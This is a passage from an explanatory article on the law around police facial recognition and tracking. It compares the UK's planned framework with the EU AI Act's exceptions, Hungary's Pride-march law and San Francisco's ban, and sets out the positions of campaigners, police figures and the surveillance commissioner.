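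A new law could also make tracking easier. The government says its framework will contain "specific powers" and support the adoption of new surveillance technologies. At present, if a police force stored sightings of everyone, challengers would have a strong argument that its legal basis was too vague. If an act of Parliament clearly allowed the storage, they would lose that argument and have to show that the system was disproportionate. Campaigners asking for a specific law should therefore care more about its contents than about whether it exists.

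### The European Union's limits, and Hungary

The EU's AI Act is stricter about live matching. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from identifying people at a distance in public places in real time, with three exceptions. Police may use live matching to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

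A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. These rules would allow a search for the woman in the green coat if her family had reported her missing and a judge agreed, but not a Met deployment looking for thousands of people at once, including anyone who has missed a court date.

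The act lets the police search recordings afterwards for a much wider range of offences. They generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect. The EU planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. The restrictions on biometric identification would probably not cover software that follows people only by their clothes.

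Hungary shows why the line between live and later searches matters. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a banned march is a petty offence, far less serious than anything on the EU's list, so live matching for that purpose would be illegal. But the police could film the march and search the pictures later. Civil liberties groups argued that a search soon enough after the event would still count as real time under the act.

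The police banned the Budapest march in June 2025. Huge crowds came anyway, though some people may have stayed away, and the police later said they would not take action against those who took part. For a marcher worried about a fine, it makes little difference whether the software identifies her during the march or a week later. A British law that restricted only live matching would therefore do little to ease that worry.

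### A city that banned it

In 2019 San Francisco became the first big American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The ban does not cover private businesses or federal agencies. Such a ban is hard to enforce if other agencies can run the searches. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside police agencies to run at least five face searches, though none had produced a match. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also banning private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

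The same San Francisco law contains a less well-known rule that is better suited to tracking because it covers any new surveillance technology, whether or not it recognises faces. City departments must have a published policy and the elected board's approval before they use the technology. Voters relaxed this rule for the police in 2024. A similar rule in Britain would have required North Tyneside's councillors to vote in public on face watchlists before the council switched them on.

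### What each side wants from the bill

Campaigners agree the present rules are inadequate but disagree about how much the police should be allowed to do. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* proposes prohibiting the technology in most cases. Liberty, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), prefers a model inspired by the EU's, with a list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation. JUSTICE wants the government to pause its purchase of 40 more vans. In June several digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint list of what they considered the minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Big Brother Watch complains in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police forces and private companies have spread the technology without specific legislation.

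Liberty's proposal seems the most useful of these for preventing tracking, if it also covers searches of recordings. Independent authorisation would limit who could be followed, which a rule about where police use facial recognition vans cannot do. Its main drawback is delay, which a law can reduce with an emergency procedure like the EU's.

Police figures have welcomed the government's plan. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, says a clearer framework will help forces adopt the technology consistently. Neil Basu, the former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports independent oversight and thinks an officer should make the final decision after each match. This check helps prevent mistaken arrests, but it would not protect people whose movements the police store without ever stopping them.

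Opinions on private use are less clearly divided. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page argues that police and businesses should meet consistent standards when they use live facial recognition in public places. The government has also promised consistency, but through separate codes. If a shop could keep sightings for longer than the police and then pass them on, the stricter police rule would lose much of its effect.

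William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had asked in February for a regulator with real powers (*Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, 2026). In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the November plan and expects facial recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. He also lists what the government has not explained, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality, how the code for businesses will be enforced, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

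He was still waiting for the bill on 17 November. Eight days later Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). Its members could ask ministers for a deletion rule and limits on searches across cameras while the government is still settling the details.
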